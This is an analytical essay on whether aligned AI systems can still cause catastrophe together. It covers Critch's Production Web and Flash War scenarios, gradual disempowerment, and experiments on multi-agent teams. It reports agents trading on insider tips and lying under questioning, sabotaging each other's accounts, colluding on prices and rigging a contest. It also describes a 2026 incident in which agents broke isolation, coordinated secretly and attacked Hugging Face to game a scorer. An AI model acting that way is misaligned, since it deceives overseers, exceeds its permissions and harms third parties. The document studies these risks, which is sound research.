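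The fall is smaller than that if everyone earns the same return on wealth and reinvests a fixed fraction of it. Wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. If the economy saves 0.99 and grows by a factor $G$, an owner who saves a fraction $s$ sees her share multiplied by

$$G^{\,s/0.99\,-\,1}.$$

For $G = 10{,}000$ and $s = 0.95$ this is 0.69, a fall of 31 per cent. Her share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold. The corrected figure helps Christiano's argument, but it depends heavily on how much she saves.

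| Fraction of income the owner saves | Growth in her wealth | Her share of the economy, as a percentage of what it was |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070 times | 11% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

Christiano estimated that the world saves about 25 per cent of its income. People who kept saving at that rate while the economy as a whole saved 99 per cent would become ten times richer but lose almost all their influence. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether they need influence to keep their wealth. Christiano noted that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than in his example, and that war has taken far more than taxes. He thought that anyone worried about such dangers should study the treaties that could prevent them.

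The calculation shows that owners can live well and still keep most of their share of the economy, provided they save most of their income. It assumes that every owner earns the same return, that companies pass the returns on to their owners, and that nobody seizes them. Critch's worry is about the first assumption. If rivals saved the same fraction of their income but earned a return one-tenth higher, an owner's share would fall by 57 per cent by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. That is nearly twice the loss from the extra spending.

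Critch described how such an advantage might arise. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges within A and makes A slightly more productive. Each gain is too small to alarm a regulator, but the gains accumulate until A threatens B, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up. The AI systems serve the members of these groups well, but the members no longer care whether humanity survives.

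Christiano asked why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human welfare can invest just as hard and spend the money later. Critch answered that people with a single simple goal cooperate more easily than people with many goals. But the companies in the Production Web compete. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival for the sake of world production would lose business, and Christiano asked for a concrete example of profitable cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. He did not explain why they would find this easier than agreeing to protect their owners, except to say that competition selects for speed and simplicity.

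This is the weakest part of the case for a slow catastrophe. Christiano did name one large advantage, which would go to companies willing to use powerful systems they have not properly aligned. But a catastrophe caused this way would again be a failure of alignment. Another commenter doubted that competition is as strict as Critch assumes, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes punish changes they dislike.

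### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, disputed the premise that nobody reaches an agreement. He pointed out that economic and military power is concentrated. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

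Shulman's argument requires only that AI systems be aligned well enough not to lie blatantly to their own governments about a coming extermination. Such systems would tell leaders that they, their families and everyone else were going to die, and would help them stop any company whose products threatened the state. The leading powers are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman compared their motive to the one that has prevented nuclear war. It would be much stronger than the motive to limit climate change, most of whose victims are strangers or not yet born. He acknowledged that the argument would fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

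Critch replied that he expected the shift towards efficiency to be too subtle to prompt a meeting of leaders. He also gave at least a 10 per cent chance this century to an extinction in which rival cultures each gradually gave up control of their technology. The first point is weaker, because honest and capable advisers ought to notice a trend that a blog post described in 2021. Shulman partly granted the second. He thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned advisers, though they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to imagine competition among ordinary companies causing a catastrophe without an extreme failure of alignment in both the companies and the governments over them.

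### Flash War

In Critch's other main story, leaders have very little time to act. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, so that neither dares to attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically with full force, and a malfunction in one of them starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, and the malfunction misleads them. Both versions contain the same RAAP, the practice of deterring a major threat with another major threat.

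Critch did not mind if people called this an accident. Either better sensors or an agreement to abandon the threats would make it less likely. A sensor that reports an attack that isn't happening has failed its own side, so the loss is both a coordination failure and an alignment failure, if alignment is defined broadly enough to include competence.

One commenter described how a war could start without any malfunction. The systems try to do what their governments want, but they are worse at military bargaining than anyone realises. Leaders trust them with it because they have done well at other things. Each system recommends a binding commitment to retaliate at once, and explains in good faith that this is the safest course. When something triggers the commitments, the leaders don't intervene, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they believe their systems will fight better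 than they would. At every step, people and systems on both sides think they are doing the best thing for their country.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand so much control to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons on its own to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining might still end in mutual destruction, but leaders would have a fair estimate of the odds. The commenter replied that governments have trusted overconfident military staffs before, and that rivalry could pressure them into skipping careful testing. Leaders might be able to judge their systems correctly only because research on cooperation between AI systems had already produced the tests they needed.

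The danger remains even if the forecasts are good. Suppose accurate advisers tell two governments that their automatic threats together create a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a war by mistake. A government that dropped its threat alone would face a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack. Both would be safer if both dropped their threats, but each keeps its own because neither can check what the other has done. Over a century, the chance of a war by mistake is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or 39 per cent, even though both governments are competent and well served. The numbers are invented, but nuclear deterrence has the same form.

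But if the risk stays small each year for a century, governments also have a century to negotiate. Another commenter took the many near misses with nuclear weapons as a sign that something pushes leaders away from the worst outcome. The Flash War is most dangerous if AI makes the yearly risk large before governments have had time to agree on how to check each other.

### Institutions that no longer need people

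The Production Web's shareholders want to live, so the story can end in catastrophe only if someone fails them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by looking at institutions whose interests can diverge from those of the people in them. Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a co-author. The paper argues that people control economies, states and cultures partly through explicit means such as voting and choosing what to buy. *Position*, the conference version, adds that institutions also stay roughly in line with human wishes because they cannot function without human participation. AI could remove that need. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, would have little reason to give a say to citizens whose work it no longer taxes.

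Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. According to *Position*, economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural changes alter how people vote and spend. A state with influence over culture could also make it harder for its citizens to organise. Humans might permanently lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise describes disempowerment and even extinction as possible after developers have prevented AI systems from seeking power for themselves.

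In an online reply to a critic, one of the team said the core of the argument is that companies, governments and other organisations develop and use most AI, and that these organisations are much less aligned with people than they appear to be. If AI systems serve them faithfully, the organisations may keep their power longer than people do. Neither test for the cause of a loss would detect this. Perfect service to each ministry and company would not prevent it, and neither would any agreement they all preferred, because they may be doing very well while the people who lose are no longer principals.

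Some critics answer that people could keep their income without working if everyone owned index funds, or if states taxed AI companies and paid out the money. One defender of the argument thought it would be hard to build a fund that tracked the whole economy. A more basic difficulty is that both remedies rely on a state continuing to enforce property rights for people it does not need, or to pay them.

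*Gradual Disempowerment* treats the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might handle hard problems much better. It adds that aligned AI could even increase people's effective control over events, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. This is a good reply if the AI serves the people affected, but not if it serves a government that no longer needs them.

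Other critics repeated Shulman's argument that people with wise and honest AI advisers would ask them what was going wrong and get a useful answer. One defender imagined an adviser agreeing that citizens are losing their influence and that only a sweeping reform of government would help, but saying it cannot assist with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching. Another defender pointed out that a system may sincerely try to do what its user wants and still offer to build a successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, if the successor would give the user some advantage, and that somebody under enough pressure will accept.

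A third contributor compared our position to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue earnestly for them. But humans conduct all the important business and make all the important decisions, and many humans and organisations have no interest in monkeys. The comparison shows why faithful representatives might not be enough for a group that contributes nothing to the economy around it. It is incomplete because the monkeys did not build the city or write its laws, whereas people will decide early on how AI systems and their owners may behave.

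The argument still lacks detail. One reader asked for more concrete scenarios and evidence, and thought the comparison with states that live on oil or mineral revenue was one of the few places that provided them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment and a loss of political power would give voters strong reasons to interrupt AI progress while they could still vote.

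### Alignment of the parts and of the whole

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the argument beyond companies and states. He writes that alignment does not compose. Systems that each meet an agreed standard may fail it as a group, and a group that meets it may still do harm once it deals with people, institutions and changing incentives. Alignment therefore has to be established again at each level.

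The game of the two rival firms already proves that this is logically correct. It is harder to tell how much harm it explains, and Großmann's examples are mixed. In one, police go where records show the most crime, so they record more crime there and send still more police. That needs only one police force and one system, and a better system would account for the effect. In another, a small hacking group asks an assistant to explain unfamiliar software, and several harmless answers together make an attack possible. The assistant in that case is serving a bad principal. Only his example of public bodies flooded with comments and applications involves many people whose systems each serve them well. It resembles the tenants who apply for every flat, and a fee or a limit on submissions would probably contain the problem.

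Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of agents behaved worse than single ones. In one, teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. He concedes that the studies use different definitions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies are evidence that present training does not carry over reliably from one agent to a group, but they do not establish whether better training would.

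Großmann's warning about hindsight applies to the exchange between Kosoy and Critch. If any bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, then the claim that aligned systems never cause catastrophes is true by definition and useless as a prediction. Großmann thinks people should judge a system by a target they fixed beforehand. Christiano's objection to the Production Web avoids this problem because it did not rely on the ending alone.

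Großmann considers two replies to his view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects pass through people and institutions that can moderate them. He agrees, but expects institutions to adapt to new incentives in ways that create new risks. Others say that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes, not lesser harms. He answers that nobody can list the catastrophes in advance, because a small change can push a complex society past a threshold. This unpredictability is a reason not to put the risk at zero, but it gives no reason to think the risk is large.

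### What remains of the premise

The claim that alignment is not enough is strongest where well-informed principals could gain from the danger or cannot escape it alone. The clearest case is two governments that keep their automatic threats. If Shulman is right, the danger there is smaller, but it remains because leaders who know the odds may still prefer a small risk of war to a rival's advantage. His argument is weaker against gradual disempowerment because it relies on leaders' fear for their own lives, and a president or chief executive could live comfortably while everyone else lost their influence. That loss could be permanent without killing anyone, so it would not always be the extinction that Critch had in mind.

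The claim that such systems could cause a catastrophe together is weakest for the case Critch made famous. Companies whose systems served their shareholders well would have little reason to use up the air, and he agreed that much better alignment would make the story implausible. The story would still work if competition undid alignment faster than owners, regulators and honest advisers could respond, but neither he nor his critics measured how fast competition would do this.

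## What experiments and incidents show about groups of AI systems

Researchers can't run the Production Web in a laboratory, but they can give the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of agents built on the same model, and compare their behavior. If teams behave as well as single agents, aligning single systems protects groups too, and separate research on groups matters less. If teams behave worse, the next question is whether improving single systems would close the gap.

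### Teams that work for one company

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams in two simulated businesses. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director and web-search intern emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The ten client requests were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits, as Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending before paying a $335 million settlement. In the software business, a project manager assigned work to coders, who approved each other's code. They built a news recommender, for which fake stories drew the most views, and a system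 that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The single agent got the same requests. In the consultancy, it also got the list of job titles and an instruction to simulate the staff's discussions, so role-play alone could not explain a difference. The researchers ran each consulting request 15 times and each software task 50 times. An AI grader scored the proposals on business value and on how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on the share of fake articles it recommended or sepsis cases it missed.

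With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics in the consultancy and in both software tasks. The ethics gap in the consultancy was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. It was still 2.27 points when the researchers left out refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. Crowdworkers who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also rated the teams' proposals worse, by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the grader had found a gap of 0.43. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the grader's (0.57).

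The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Once a manager had split up a job, agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, did not consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a coding agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much fake news as possible.

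In this study, "less aligned" means less obedient to the developer's rules, as measured by the ethics score, which is different from being less aligned with a principal. The client had asked for profit, so a team that proposed a lucrative and probably illegal scheme may have followed the client's request more closely than a single agent that refused. It failed the borrowers, patients and readers whom the rules protect. Working in a team weakened the limits that a developer had set on what its model would do for a client. Whether it also harmed the client depends on how the client would weigh the profit against a $335 million settlement.

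Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference in ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a team and a single agent. The last column, calculated by adding the researchers' estimates, compares a team using the newer model with a single agent using the older one.

| Setting | Team minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Team minus single agent, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 team minus single Opus 4.1 agent |
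|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.021 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.017 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.071 |

The gap nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task but did not change in the news task. The researchers concluded that better training of single agents can close the gap, but not reliably. The last column is more encouraging for work on single systems, because even in the news task the newer model improved the team's score by more than the team lost through working as a group. The two models differ in many ways besides alignment, though, so nobody can say which change helped. The teams' advantage in business also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy, so a company that cared only about that advantage would have a reason to prefer the older model.

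The gap also varied between developers. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was similar in size to Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no consistent gap because its single agents already scored low on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-mini could not reliably format their emails. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the organisation's structure affected ethics much less than telling some of the agents to ignore ethics.

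Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, tested seven open-weight models in a simulated investment firm. The agent managing the firm's portfolio receives an illegal tip about a coming merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons, and then answers a manager who asks directly whether it knew. In the team version, one agent gathers information, another recommends a trade, and a third decides and writes the report. The researchers ran each model 100 times under every combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, for a total of 14,000 runs per arrangement of agents.

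Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs, and teams did so in 68.2 per cent. Single agents traded and then kept up a false story under questioning in 31.0 per cent of runs, and teams did so in 62.2 per cent. So 88 per cent of the single agents that traded kept lying about it, as did 91 per cent of the teams. Teams were nearly twice as likely to trade illegally, but once they had traded, they were about as likely as single agents to keep lying.

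Training the agents individually made the teams behave better. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. The share of runs in which teams traded illegally then fell from 68 to 37 per cent, and the share with persistent deception fell from 62 to 30 per cent. Teams of trained agents behaved about as well as untrained agents working alone. Another method uses a small honest model to guide the training of a larger one. Among teams that had ethical instructions but faced a threat to the firm's survival, it cut persistent deception from 80 to 3 per cent.

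These results come from variations on one story, and an AI model judged the outcomes. Two of the four sets of instructions told the agents to maximise profit or to be ruthless, so the averages include many runs in which the firm got roughly what it asked for. Still, both studies suggest that good behaviour in single agents carries over only partly to a team, and that improving the single agents improves the team.

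### Whether abler models work together better

Some of the teams' mistakes were failures of skill, and skill might improve without special effort as models get better. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 41 Qwen and LLaMA models released between 2023 and 2025. It compared their accuracy on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and science with their accuracy on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and emotions, and on 198 questions about planning in four cooperative games. Among Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.64 on the ordinary tests between the first and third generations, but only from 0.44 to 0.55 on the tests of understanding. The newer models eliminated 53 per cent of the errors on the ordinary tests and 20 per cent of those on the tests of understanding, so the difference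 is not explained by the smaller room for improvement on the latter. On the planning questions, the accuracy of models of this size stayed between 0.2 and 0.35 up to the generation before the latest.

The models in this study answered questions on their own, so the results don't show how they would treat each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes live groups of Claude agents, is the source of Großmann's quotation that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." In one of its experiments, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. Over 400 runs for each model, groups of Mythos 5, one of the most capable models tested, chose correctly about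 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Anthropic's figures only partly fit its statement. Even the best groups did worse than one well-informed agent, but the most capable model did far better than the others, so greater capability seems to help. It is unclear how much of the improvement came without special effort, because Anthropic does not say how much practice with other agents each model had in training.

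### Agents with conflicting instructions

The agents in the experiments described so far all had the same job, but Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours the agents came to see each other as saboteurs. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. In 120 runs per model, most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of the Mythos models' truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then relented.

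The sabotage was both an alignment failure and a coordination failure. Few users would want an assistant to lock a colleague's account without asking, so an agent that served its user well would have stopped and reported the conflict. A truce at the start would also have prevented the damage, but in some truces the agents agreed to things their principals might reject. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and after it won, the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for.

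Agents have also cooperated in ways that harmed customers. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, gave them the same costs and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Each agent served its own seller well and the sellers had the agreement they preferred, so neither test for the cause of a loss detects a problem, even though the customers, who had no agent in the market, paid higher prices.

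In other experiments, similar agents failed together. When Anthropic gave a group of agents a shared computer system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This suggests that copies of one model do not restrain themselves just because they are copies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could talk. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

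Agents' messages to each other can also be misleading evidence of what they will do. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel inside a larger team that shared one goal. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to. But the researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to work against the team and then often chose actions that did not harm it. Counting only suspicious messages would therefore have overstated the danger.

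### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they discovered that they could reach each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

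OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and reports that they were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as a prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the outside inquiry, estimated in a summary of the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

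All the agents worked for OpenAI, so this was single/multi delegation. If each agent had served OpenAI perfectly, none would have attacked, which makes the attack an alignment failure rather than a coordination failure. OpenAI did not want the attack, so the problem was not a missing agreement between it and Hugging Face. The agents also coordinated unusually well. They divided up the work, appointed organisers and set rules for sharing equipment, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This cooperation made the damage worse. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

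Competition between laboratories could have encouraged OpenAI to run such a model hastily, with reduced safeguards, which would be an earlier coordination failure. Neither company document gives evidence of this, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked.

It is also unclear how much the group caused its members' bad behaviour. METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they expected the results to be useful and tended to help their peers. One agent, quoted by Großmann, reasoned that the task was impossible and "peers doing it. We should continue". This looks like bad behaviour spreading between agents, but the agents on the board were a small minority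 of those OpenAI had started, and many had found it because they were already trying to cheat. Measuring the group's influence would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without the board.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company chose the period and questions they would cover. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the inquiry did not cover this. The number of agents involved and their broad aims seem well established, but why each one joined is less certain.

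### What an experiment with rival principals would need

The table sorts this evidence by kind of delegation, including Critch's "zero/multi" for research with no particular human principal.

| Evidence | Kind of delegation | Whose aims conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: consultancies and software teams | Single/multi | A client's profit and the developer's rules |
| Onyame and colleagues: insider trading | Single/multi | A firm's profit and the law |
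| Nakamura and colleagues: secret channels | Single/multi | Two agents and the rest of their team |
| Hu and colleagues: question sets | Zero/multi | Nobody's |
| Anthropic: group decisions | Single/multi | Nobody's |
| Anthropic: software rewriting and price-setting | Multi/multi in form only | Invented users and sellers |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Single/multi | OpenAI and its own agents |

Only Anthropic's software-rewriting and price-setting experiments resemble the situation that worried Critch. In both, one research team wrote all the instructions, and no real user lost work or real seller lost money. The only case with real victims had one principal. This evidence is relevant to whether alignment carries over from one agent to a team, but it provides very little information about whether rivals whose AI systems serve them well would harm each other or the rest of the world.

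A better experiment would recruit people who keep whatever money their agents earn. Each pair of participants would play the careful-or-fast game of the two rival firms, with an agent acting for each person. In half the pairs, the agents would be language models. In the other half, each agent would be a simple program that calculates the best move for its owner given what the rival is likely to do, which is enough to serve the owner perfectly in a game this small. Half the pairs in each group could also sign a contract to be careful, which the experimenters would enforce. As in the earlier example, the four conditions would be neither remedy, each one alone, and both together. Researchers could then use measured totals instead of invented ones to calculate how much each remedy adds, whether it is introduced first or second.

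The perfect servant is the weak point because in a real market nobody can write down everything an owner wants, so no program can serve as the standard. Researchers could instead let the owner inspect and reverse each move, but that would slow the agent down, and speed is often why people delegate. They would also have to record what each owner wants before play begins, to avoid the hindsight that Großmann warns about. Finally, they would need agents from several developers, because a precise figure from 120 runs of one model may not hold for another, as the contrast between Claude and GPT-4.1 shows.

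Two further conditions would make the experiment more useful. In one, the agents could propose and sign contracts without being told to. If well-aligned agents regularly reached the careful outcome, their owners would get most of the benefits of an agreement without anyone designing one for them. The other would include people who have no agent but whose earnings depend on what the agents do, as the customers' did in Anthropic's market, because an agreement that satisfies every owner can still harm these people.

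## Can cooperation research wait until aligned AI can do it?

Even if experiments proved that well-aligned agents often harm each other's owners, people might not need to work on the problem now, because aligned AI systems might later solve it faster than people could and before it became dangerous. Someone can therefore believe that coordination failures threaten human survival and still advise researchers to leave them alone for now, but that advice depends on aligned AI solving the problem in time.

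*Cooperation research* looks for ways that AI systems with different principals can reach agreements, keep them, and check that others are keeping them.

### The case for waiting

Kosoy, who read the Production Web as an ordinary alignment failure, began by restating Critch's argument in a stronger form. In this version, making a system safer reduces what it can do, so systems that cannot make deals will either lose business to less careful rivals or give up safety to keep up. Systems that can make deals will agree to stay safe. Because these deals benefit everyone who joins them, companies will want cooperative systems as soon as somebody knows how to build them.

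Kosoy saw merit in this but also a weakness. Anyone with an aligned, uncooperative system could ask it to design a cooperative successor. An uncooperative system would also have a reason to change itself if it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same. She thought more research was needed, but found it plausible that solving single/single alignment would solve cooperation too.

The game of the two rival firms shows what her argument requires. Each firm gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are fast, and a firm that is careful alone gets 0. Suppose a system that always goes fast could become a conditional cooperator, which is careful only with partners it recognises as conditional cooperators. With probability $p$ it meets a genuine one and gets 3 instead of 1. With probability $f$ it meets an impostor, which looks cooperative and then goes fast, and it gets 0 instead of 1. If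 the change costs $c$, the expected gain is

$$2p - f - c.$$

With no impostors and a cost of 0.1, the system gains by changing whenever $p$ is above 5 per cent, so a small chance is enough. But if 10 per cent of partners are genuine and 20 per cent are impostors, it loses 0.1 by changing. Kosoy's argument works if systems can tell genuine partners from impostors, and finding reliable ways to do that is a large part of cooperation research.

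Shulman doubted the value of multi-agent reinforcement learning, one field that Critch recommended, because aligned systems could do that work once they were smart enough. He added that the more important coordination problems seem to come earlier, between the people developing AI. So he proposed postponing only the technical study of how AI systems interact, and his second point makes agreements between laboratories and governments more urgent. Christiano similarly wanted people to improve institutions in anticipation of AI and to make AI better at the tasks that help guide society. If AI improved at those tasks, it could do useful cooperation research sooner.

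On the optimistic view in ARCHES, people will coordinate by ordinary means, so AI does not need to do the research. Besides the Montreal Protocol, Critch and Krueger cite the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, created and governed these rules by "rough consensus and running code". Both cases were easier than an arms race, though. A computer that ignores the common rules mostly cuts itself off, so its owner has little to gain by cheating. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to have time to negotiate.

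### The case against waiting

Critch and Krueger cite the flash crash and the First World War as precedents for the pessimistic view. They also offer a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than they do today. Science and diplomacy might flourish. But if polluting industries sped up the most, they could quickly wreck the environment, and the sudden changes in power might tempt people to seize more of it by force.

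Critch and Krueger allow that the fast thinkers might also speed up multi/multi research, so the outcome depends on which moves faster, the danger or the remedy. Let $t_{\text{trust}}$ be the date when people can trust AI systems with cooperation research, and $t_{\text{danger}}$ the date when rival systems could do irreversible damage. Let $R$ be the years of research still needed at human speed, $k$ the factor by which AI speeds it up, and $A$ the years that people need to test, negotiate and adopt the results. Waiting is safe if

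$$t_{\text{trust}} + \frac{R}{k} + A \;\le\; t_{\text{danger}}.$$

Suppose the research would take people ten years, AI does it twenty times faster, and adoption takes two years. The remedy then arrives 2.5 years after $t_{\text{trust}}$. If people do four of the ten years' research beforehand, it arrives after 2.3 years, only slightly sooner. But each year of negotiation that they finish beforehand saves a full year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects very fast AI research should worry less about unfinished theory and more about the steps that AI cannot hurry. AI could help with some of those steps, for example by drafting agreements, but governments would still have to believe each other's inspectors.

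This calculation assumes that nothing irreversible happens before $t_{\text{danger}}$. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, explain how that assumption could fail. They consider conflicts that no principal would endorse on reflection, between artificial general intelligences (AI systems about as versatile as people). Conflict research adds to alignment research only if such systems sometimes fight even though fighting is wasteful, and alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary to prevent the fighting.

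Alignment can be insufficient if developers lock in designs, or systems lock in decisions, that later knowledge cannot undo. Suppose two governments dispute a seabed, and each has an aligned system negotiating for it. Each system makes a binding commitment to accept no less than 60 per cent, expecting the other to settle for 40. The claims add up to 120 per cent, and each side has promised to fight for its share. If either system discovers a good method of compromise a month later, it will be too late to use it. A government could forbid its system to make such commitments, but its rival could then commit first and take 60 per cent, so both governments would need to forbid them together.

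Clifton and colleagues also explain why capable systems might fail to adopt existing remedies. Two rational rivals can avoid some fights if each can prove what it knows and bind itself to a deal. But adopting the tools for this may be risky early in a rivalry, and some proofs and commitments may be too hard to compute. Better commitments would not solve conflicts that arise because the systems fail to coordinate on one of several acceptable deals, or because one of them has acquired a taste for harming others.

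An aligned system can also learn its principal's mistakes. Negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. A system that learned its principal's wishes from his past bargaining might conclude that he wants the other side to do badly. Clifton and colleagues suggest methods that correct for this bias. People would need such methods before letting the system negotiate for them, and arguably before asking it to design a negotiator.

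Clifton and colleagues describe these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. They expect the main disagreement to be about quantities, such as how probable each kind of conflict is and how much specific work would reduce it. Their analysis therefore shows that waiting can fail, but not that it probably would.

In the argument over the Flash War, the commenter who doubted that leaders could judge how well their systems negotiate listed what they would need: simulations that test how a system bargains, tools for inspecting how it reasons about other systems, agreed norms for settling conflicts, and enough researchers' time to apply all of this. The same difficulty affects research, because an owner who cannot tell whether a system bargains well will struggle to tell whether it has designed a good bargainer. Asking the system may not help, since even an honest system can be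 overconfident about a skill it has never had to use in earnest.

Critch himself objected to the plan of repairing systems after release. He accepted that an extremely well-aligned system might immediately redesign itself to be more transparent and fair, because its users would benefit, but he did not want to rely on this. He preferred to build systems that fit safely into society from the start, and thought this was necessary to get the risk of existential catastrophe below about 3 per cent or 1 per cent.

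### Research benefits and deployment benefits

Both cases can be right, because progress on alignment has two opposing effects. Critch and Krueger distinguish *research benefits*, which come from what researchers learn, from *deployment benefits*, which come from putting a system into use.

Understanding the simplest kind of delegation, in which one system follows one person's instructions, helps researchers study delegation with several systems or several people, and then with both. Kosoy and Shulman rely on this when they expect aligned systems to advance cooperation research.

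When companies release well-aligned systems to many different customers, they create a situation the designers never studied, with many principals and many AI systems, so errors are likely. Society usually learns from the mistakes of releasing a product too early, but it cannot learn from one that kills everyone.

Critch and Krueger list further side effects of good single/single methods. Competing institutions might become more willing to release very powerful systems and so race harder. Methods that work on weak systems might also create false confidence about strong ones. For example, switching off a faulty system works well when little depends on it, but not when it runs a country's food distribution.

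Cooperation research has side effects too. Critch, as well as Clifton and colleagues, acknowledge that methods that help AI systems bargain could also help them collude against people. Kosoy pointed out that if alignment is flawed, it may be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a small example, since they were poorly aligned and their skill at dividing up the work made them more dangerous. Early cooperation research can therefore do harm if developers apply it to systems that do not yet serve their principals.

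### Whether alignment research could wait as well

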